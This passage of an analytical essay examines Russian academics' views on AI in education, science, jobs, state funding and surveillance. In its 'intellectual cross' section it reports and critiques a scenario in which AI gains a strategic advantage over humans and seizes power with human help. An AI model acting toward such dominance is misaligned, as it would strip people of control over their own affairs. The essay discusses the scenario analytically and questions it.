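Other Russian academics had reached different conclusions in 2023. In *ChatGPT в высшем образовании и науке* ("ChatGPT in Higher Education and Science"), Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky (2023) discussed a student at the Russian State University for the Humanities who wrote his bachelor's thesis with ChatGPT in 38 hours. A plagiarism checker rated the text 82% original, and nobody noticed that he had used ChatGPT until he announced it. His university proposed restricting access to ChatGPT, while the science minister called the thesis an experiment and said that universities should change their assignments.

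The student had used some judgement of his own, though his examiners could not tell how much. He wrote the outline himself after his supervisor rejected earlier versions, checked the sources because ChatGPT invented some, and rewrote confused passages. He also had ChatGPT reword parts of another graduate's thesis. ChatGPT helped least with the practical chapter, about the company where he worked, because he knew far more about the company than its answers contained.

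Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky think bans are useless and possibly harmful. They argue that essays and summaries are no longer useful as tests, so universities should go back to assessing spoken answers. They also think AI could give detailed feedback on essays, which teachers rarely have time to do, and note that it already teaches chess very well. Their case for oral exams would support Malinetsky's wish to let university teachers choose their own students, although his argument is about responsibility and doesn't mention AI.

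Alexei Semenov, a mathematician and full member of the Academy, disagrees with Malinetsky about what a person needs to know. *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society"; Semenov, 2023) describes an "extended personality" that includes a person's phone and the internet as external memory. Skill then lies in asking the right question and picking out the useful answer. Semenov recalls that Socrates, in one of Plato's dialogues, expected writing to destroy knowledge. Days before Semenov finished the article, a council he sat on agreed to allow simple calculators in the ninth-grade maths exam, a change he had sought for decades.

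Semenov wants schools to teach "big ideas", much as Malinetsky wants them to teach order parameters. But Semenov would have pupils discover these ideas from primary school onwards, partly by comparing contradictory answers found online. Whether this works depends on how much a pupil must already know to spot a wrong answer, and the Turkish results suggest that many pupils will take the answer if the tool offers it.

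### How AI might harm science

Malinetsky says very little about harm to science itself. The summary of the 2026 paper warns that careless use of AI could break down "the entire educational and scientific structure", but the paper's examples come from schools, exams and student programming. The 2025 article lists "science in the age of AI" as a keyword, but its complaints about research concern problems that AI did not cause, namely a dissertation with a 160-page bibliography and the state's decision to take the Academy's institutes away from it.

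Semenov had already described in 2023 how a language model, which is not designed to produce true statements, can write an article that looks like science but contains an unsupported number. If enough such texts circulate, they pollute the knowledge on which other researchers rely. He proposed a protected digital archive of material checked by human experts, the "Ark of Knowledge" at Moscow State University. GPT-4 did fabricate a source when Ivakhnenko and Nikolsky asked it for a literature review, citing a non-existent article, supposedly from 2016, with "ChatGPT" in its title.

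Surveys from 2026 describe strain on science more than breakdown. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026), who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI thus seems to produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise describes experimental checks as still slow and expensive, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

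Even so, many researchers are unhappy with AI. In a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, 31% said AI was now harming research and 23% said it was helping, according to BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026). Almost 60% thought they would fall behind without it. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% felt they had enough training. Malinetsky's warning might have been more useful if he had said which part of science would fail first. Peer review seems more likely to fail first than discovery.

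### Half of American jobs

On work, Malinetsky relies on Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that half of American workers will lose their current occupations. He repeated it in the joint papers of 2025 and 2026, still placing the loss 10 to 15 years ahead, although Lee had made the forecast in *AI Superpowers* in 2018. Lee was also more cautious. He wrote that AI would be technically able to replace 40–50% of American jobs within fifteen years, and that actual losses might lag by another decade.

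Malinetsky and colleagues support the forecast with the example of Vera, a Russian recruiting robot. Vera can handle 1,600 calls a day at about a tenth of the cost of a human recruiter, who handles 40 to 50. The comparison does not measure how well the people Vera selected did their jobs.

Eight years after Lee's book, American employment shows no sign of losses on that scale. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America (December 2026). Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one American job in 800, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported by Fortune (December 2026).

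Young people may be the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no clear fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. If AI is responsible, the harm so far has come mostly from employers creating fewer openings rather than cutting existing jobs.

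### Late Rome and the productivity puzzle

Malinetsky expects idleness to do more harm than poverty. He and his co-authors write that people without work in late Rome demanded bread, shows and handouts, and would not defend their city. They say the barbarians first took Rome because its inhabitants were busy with a theatrical performance or thought the attack was none of their business. The 2026 paper cites unnamed psychologists for the claim that only 1–2% of people are able and willing to do creative work.

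The historical comparison is doubtful. The phrase "bread and circuses" comes from the poet Juvenal, who wrote about three centuries before the Goths took Rome in 410. Edward Gibbon, whom the authors cite, writes that sieges had already starved the city and that someone inside opened a gate at midnight. The story of the distracted audience is closer to what the priest Salvian wrote about Carthage. The comparison also assumes that people who lose their occupation will not find another, and Lee's estimate of what machines can do does not establish this.

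Malinetsky also argues that computers barely raised productivity. He measures this by multifactor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by extra labour and capital. Ivanov and Malinetsky say it grew by 0.2% a year in the Middle Ages and 2.5% a year in America's "golden decade" around 1960, and that its growth rate has since fallen almost tenfold. They add that research by the economist Robert Solow in the 1980s found significant gains from computers only in the industry that made them.

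The slowdown is real, but the claim leaves out the late 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel credited computers and related technology with about two thirds of that period's acceleration in American output per hour. The authors' graph also stops in 2015, so it can't show the effect of language models.

The productivity claim is hard to reconcile with the forecast about jobs. If machines replaced half the workforce within 10 to 15 years and total output stayed the same, output per remaining worker would double, growing about 5–7% a year. The 2025 article presents both computers' weak record on productivity and the predicted loss of jobs without connecting them. The 2026 paper more carefully predicts hundreds of millions of "superfluous people" only if the hoped-for rise in productivity arrives.

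## What did he want the Russian state to do, and what did he fear from AI in power?

Malinetsky thought Russia should press ahead with AI despite these dangers. In his autumn 2023 talk, he proposed a national computing project on the scale of the Soviet atomic and space programmes, with its own ministry and 200 to 250 times as much money for AI. In 2025 and 2026, he and his co-authors also insisted that AI should never be more than an assistant.

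### A ministry for computers

In the talk, Malinetsky borrowed Keldysh's view that a country should have one or two scientific priorities, because people able to lead such projects are rare. His first priority for today's Russia was biotechnology and medicine, and his second was "third nature", or computing and telecommunications. The Soviet ministry behind the atomic project had employed more than 800,000 people, about 8,000 of them scientists. He wanted a "Ministry of Mathematical and Computer Industry" and a deputy prime minister in charge of the field, because he thought private business could not do the job.

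His reasons were partly military. The Nobel laureate Zhores Alferov had told him that electronic components determine 80–95% of what a modern weapon can do, and he thought the war in Ukraine had proved Alferov right. The leading Russian chipmaker, Mikron, was making chips with features 90–180 nanometres wide, while Taiwan's TSMC held 90% of the market for 5–10 nanometres. Malinetsky put Russia about 20 years behind and said that, judging by a 2022 government policy document, it would still be 10 years behind in 2030.

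He hoped that "minifabs", small chip factories costing $5–20 million instead of $3–5 billion, would help Russia catch up. They would be of little use for advanced AI, because the ones he described work on wafers half an inch across, with an area of about 127 square millimetres. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, has an area of 814 square millimetres.

In *Реабилитируйте науку!* ("Rehabilitate Science!", August 2024), Malinetsky repeated his call for a ministry. He compared the state of Russian electronics with that of Soviet nuclear weapons in 1945, when the government gave a special committee the single task of building an atomic bomb and had one four years later. He also complained that too many bodies supervised Russian science, including a commission under the deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko. A new ministry might add one more, and he didn't say which of the others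 should be abolished.

### Where "300 times less than China" comes from

Malinetsky gave no source in 2023 for his claim that Russia spent 300 times less on AI than China. The August 2024 article puts the figure at 350 times, also without a source. Ivanov and Malinetsky repeated 350 in 2026 and cited a "2020 index", which is the *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021) from the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Its compilers counted only government money and estimated that the Russian state had spent 8.7 billion roubles (about $118 million) from 2018 to 2020. Malinetsky was therefore using the present tense for a gap measured before ChatGPT existed.

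China's economy is also about ten times the size of Russia's. As a share of GDP, Russian state spending was 35 times lower, not 350, which makes his proposed increase look very different:

| Increase in Russian state spending | What it would achieve, on the almanac's figures |
|---|---|
| 3–5 times | The rise its compilers recommended for AI research |
| 35 times | China's share of GDP |
| 200–250 times | About six to seven times China's share of GDP |
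| 350 times | China's total |

Vladimir Betelin, a full member of the Academy and scientific director of a Moscow computing institute, gives a later figure in *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("Scientific Problems of Ensuring Technological Sovereignty in AI"). Betelin (2024) reports that federal government bodies spent 19.1 billion roubles on AI from 2019 to 2023. That is about 3.8 billion a year, compared with 2.9 billion in the almanac, but the two counts cover different things. There is no known comparison with China for 2025 or 2026 that uses the almanac's method.

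A ratio of state budgets also excludes most of the money now going into AI. Ivanov and Malinetsky themselves mention Stargate, the American data-centre project announced in January 2025, whose mainly private backers planned to invest $500 billion.

### The network that officials blocked

Malinetsky blames much of Russia's lag on officials. In the 2023 talk, he said that whoever runs a complex system needs feedback on its state and capabilities. In a country, the civil service is supposed to provide it. He thought the Soviet Union had lost its chance between 1953 and 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev ignored repeated advice to develop electronics. The ambassador to Washington told Khrushchev about Silicon Valley, and Colonel Anatoly Kitov proposed a computer network for managing the economy.

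His main example is OGAS, a planned network for collecting and processing economic data from across the Soviet Union, designed by the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov and his colleagues. In 2023, Malinetsky said that the heads of the Central Statistical Administration and other bureaucrats had stopped the project because they feared losing their jobs and power. In 2026, Ivanov and Malinetsky blamed ministries that wanted to keep planning industry by industry. If the state had built OGAS, they wrote, the internet would probably have been Soviet and Russia would now be an AI superpower.

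Officials did obstruct the project, but Khrushchev was not solely to blame. In 1970, six years after he fell from power, the Politburo turned down the full plan when the finance minister opposed it. OGAS also probably would not have worked as Malinetsky imagines, because it would have relied on figures from factories, and a manager who exaggerated output on paper could have done the same at a terminal.

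Ivanov and Malinetsky partly recognise this problem. They quote the defence minister Andrei Belousov's rule that people may make mistakes but may not lie, and say it will change nothing until someone finds out who is lying and who benefits. Their example, surprisingly bold for a Russian academic journal, is elections, which they describe as an important form of feedback. They report that a research project developed mathematics for detecting falsified results, and that state bodies showed great interest but nobody has yet put the method to practical use. A ministry that does not want bad news could ignore an AI system just as easily.

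### Strength before treaties

Malinetsky also argued in 2023 that Russia needed computing power before it could negotiate over computer security. He said the Soviet Union and the United States had been able to cut nuclear warheads more than fourfold and keep weapons out of space because their arsenals were comparable. He thought the same was probably true of computers.

The history only partly supports him. In 1967, when the United States had nearly four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Comparable strength may matter more for agreements that limit the number of weapons. But warheads are much easier to count than copies of a program, and more countries are now involved. Stefanovich (2025), in *Russia in Global Affairs*, describes a rapid increase in the number of actors in the new technological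 arms race, so a balance between two powers may do little to bring about an agreement.

In *Искусственный интеллект и геополитика* ("Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics", July 2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy called for clear rules and international cooperation to prevent an AI arms race. Malinetsky's approach, by contrast, would have Russia speed up first and negotiate later, which could encourage such a race.

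### The "electronic prison"

In their 2025 article, Malinetsky and colleagues write that Western elites intend to run a world of infantilised adults as an "electronic prison". It would have no walls or bars, but Big Brother could find out at any moment where people were, what they were doing and with whom. They say Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, sets this out plainly in his book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. As evidence, they quote milestones for 2025, including a trillion sensors connected to the internet, smartphones for 90% of the population and internet-connected clothes for 10% of people.

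Malinetsky and his co-authors have mistaken a forecast for an intention. None of the lines they quote describes a plan to control anyone. The 2025 article presents the milestones as things humanity was supposed to achieve, while the 2026 paper calls them turning points "expected" by 2025. The second description is the accurate one, because Schwab took the list from a survey of executives and experts about what they thought would happen. A trillion sensors could make surveillance easier, and Schwab himself had warned in 2016 that new technology would give governments more power to watch and control people.

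The 2026 paper gives a more concrete example, social scoring. Ivanov and Malinetsky describe a rating that combines tax and police records with people's purchases, social media activity and images from facial-recognition cameras. People with a bad rating may be unable to book a plane ticket, get a mortgage or send their child to a private school. They call the use of such systems a "civilisational choice". Their source is an article about China, though they do not name the country. The article makes the Chinese system sound more uniform than it is, since China has no single score for every citizen and its national blacklists mostly concern companies and people who defy court orders.

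Neither paper discusses surveillance by the Russian state, which belongs in an argument about the danger of AI in the hands of the powerful. In 2023, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition after his peaceful one-man protest on the metro.

### Forgeries and machine wars

Malinetsky and his co-authors have a stronger case on forgery. In their 2025 example of a fake call from the boss, the caller mentions things that only the real boss should know and then asks for a small favour. They say acquaintances of one of them lost a flat to an AI-assisted fraud of this sort. They also say Russian police solve only one computer crime in five, a share they expect AI to lower.

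Some of their other evidence is weaker. They credit AI with the success of Vovan and Lexus, two Russian pranksters who trick foreign politicians on calls, but the pair said they used make-up, not AI, in a well-known 2021 hoax. They also say in the 2026 paper that cybercrime cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025, but that number is a forecast Cybersecurity Ventures published in 2020.

The 2025 article cites the saying that a squadron moves at the speed of its slowest ship. The authors write that humans are now the slowest part of many weapons systems and also need protection. They imagine swarms of tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny robots, "silicon locusts", against which people would be powerless, and conclude that machines will have to fight machines. Ivanov and Malinetsky likewise expect "unmanned wars" between AI-controlled systems that find and strike targets.

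### The assistant rule and the worst scenarios

Ivanov and Malinetsky want AI to be an assistant with a clearly defined set of tasks, not a "master" or a "joker", the card that can stand in for any other. They believe AI can rule people only if people let it. In their paper, they do not list the tasks or say who would enforce the limits.

They base their case for caution on the theory of risk management, which they trace to marine insurance in the fifteenth century. A merchant house choosing between voyages would list the $N$ possible scenarios for each. It would then multiply the probability of each scenario, $p_i$, by the gain or loss it would bring, $x_i$, and add up the results:

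$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i$$

The best project is the one with the highest $S$. Ivanov and Malinetsky warn that managers often leave out scenarios that seem very bad or almost impossible, and that this has repeatedly led to disaster. Malinetsky had made a similar point in August 2024, when he wrote that Russia's leaders had evidently expected events in Ukraine to go very differently.

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether AI should award welfare benefits by itself or only draft decisions for an official. The figures below are invented, in millions of roubles:

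| Scenario | Probability | AI decides alone | AI drafts, official decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 90% | +100 | +60 |
| Works badly | 9% | −100 | −100 |
| Disaster | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| **$S$ with every scenario** | | **−19** | **+35** |
| **$S$ without the disaster** | | **+81** | **+45** |

If officials leave out the disaster, they will choose to let AI decide alone, though the full calculation shows an expected loss.

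Under the formula, however, letting AI decide alone would be better than using it as an assistant if the chance of disaster in this example were below about 0.4% and the system worked well in the remaining cases. Nobody can reliably measure such a small probability for a new technology. The formula also suits an insurer better than a government, because an insurer can spread its losses over many voyages, while a country has only one administration to lose. That is a reason to give ruinous scenarios even more weight than $S$ does.

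### The intellectual cross

The worst scenario in the 2026 paper is Ivanov's "intellectual cross", a graph of IQ over time in which the line for AI rises until it crosses the line for humans. People first teach AI, then the two learn from each other. After a "point of no return", AI gains a strategic advantage and turns people into servants or slaves, if it still needs them. The authors think AI would seize power with human help, because some people always side with whoever is winning.

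They rate some AI systems above Nobel laureates, so the lines on the graph should already have crossed, yet AI has not enslaved anyone. Power also depends on who controls money, weapons and computers, which IQ does not measure. The idea that people might hand power to AI is more convincing. An official who always approves the machine's recommendation has given up much of his authority, even if he still signs the papers.

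Ivanov and Malinetsky doubt that "trusted AI" can solve the problem. The term, common in Russian policy, covers systems that are supposed to be reliable, safe, transparent, accountable, fair and ethical, among other things. They joke that neither philosophers nor wizards ever dreamed of such marvels. Their main objection is that nobody can reliably correct a trained network. Yet on the same page they quote, apparently with approval, a plan to create "trusted solutions" for industry, health care, finance and government. Narrow systems may be easier to test than general ones, which would fit the two men's assistant rule, but Ivanov and Malinetsky do not make that argument.

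### Can Russia race for leadership and still limit AI?

Malinetsky wants Russia to become an AI superpower and also wants to restrict what AI may do. The best defence of this position is a programmers' saying he quoted in 2023, a wish to be able to do everything without having to do it all. A country that can build its own systems can choose which jobs to give them, whereas one that imports them has to accept many of its foreign suppliers' decisions. Much of his computing project would also go into chips and ordinary electronics, which Russia could use without giving AI any authority.

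The defence is weakest in war. If people are the slowest part of the system, an army that keeps them in charge will fear losing to one that doesn't. In 2026, Ivanov and Malinetsky avoid this problem by leaving military uses out of their discussion of risk, so they don't address how the assistant rule would apply in the field where the pressure to break it is probably greatest.

Betelin wanted evidence that AI was worthwhile before the state spent more on it. He reported in 2024 that federal bodies had achieved little with their 19.1 billion roubles, and that some factories had found AI unable to tell the colours of wires and cables. He wanted Russia to replace foreign neural networks with domestic ones that have a mathematical proof of stability, and to develop AI only where it would be cheaper or faster than existing methods. His test of economic benefit is a useful check on Malinetsky's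 200-fold increase. His demand for proof would rule out all of today's large language models, Russian or foreign, because nobody has such a proof for them.

Russian policy has since moved towards wider use of AI. At Sberbank's AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered broad use of the technology, according to slides from FRC CSC (2026), the Academy's research centre for computer science and control. He also called for a national task force on generative AI, which is closer to the central direction Malinetsky wanted, though far short of a ministry.

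The plan for "trusted solutions" that Ivanov and Malinetsky quote is more modest than his computing project. They credit it to the 2020 index, but it seems to come from a resolution the Academy's Presidium passed on 25 November 2025. It recommends building large Russian models and using them to make specialised ones with 10–20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The plan promises to create these smaller models without "excessive resources". Because they would have specific jobs, they would suit the assistant rule.
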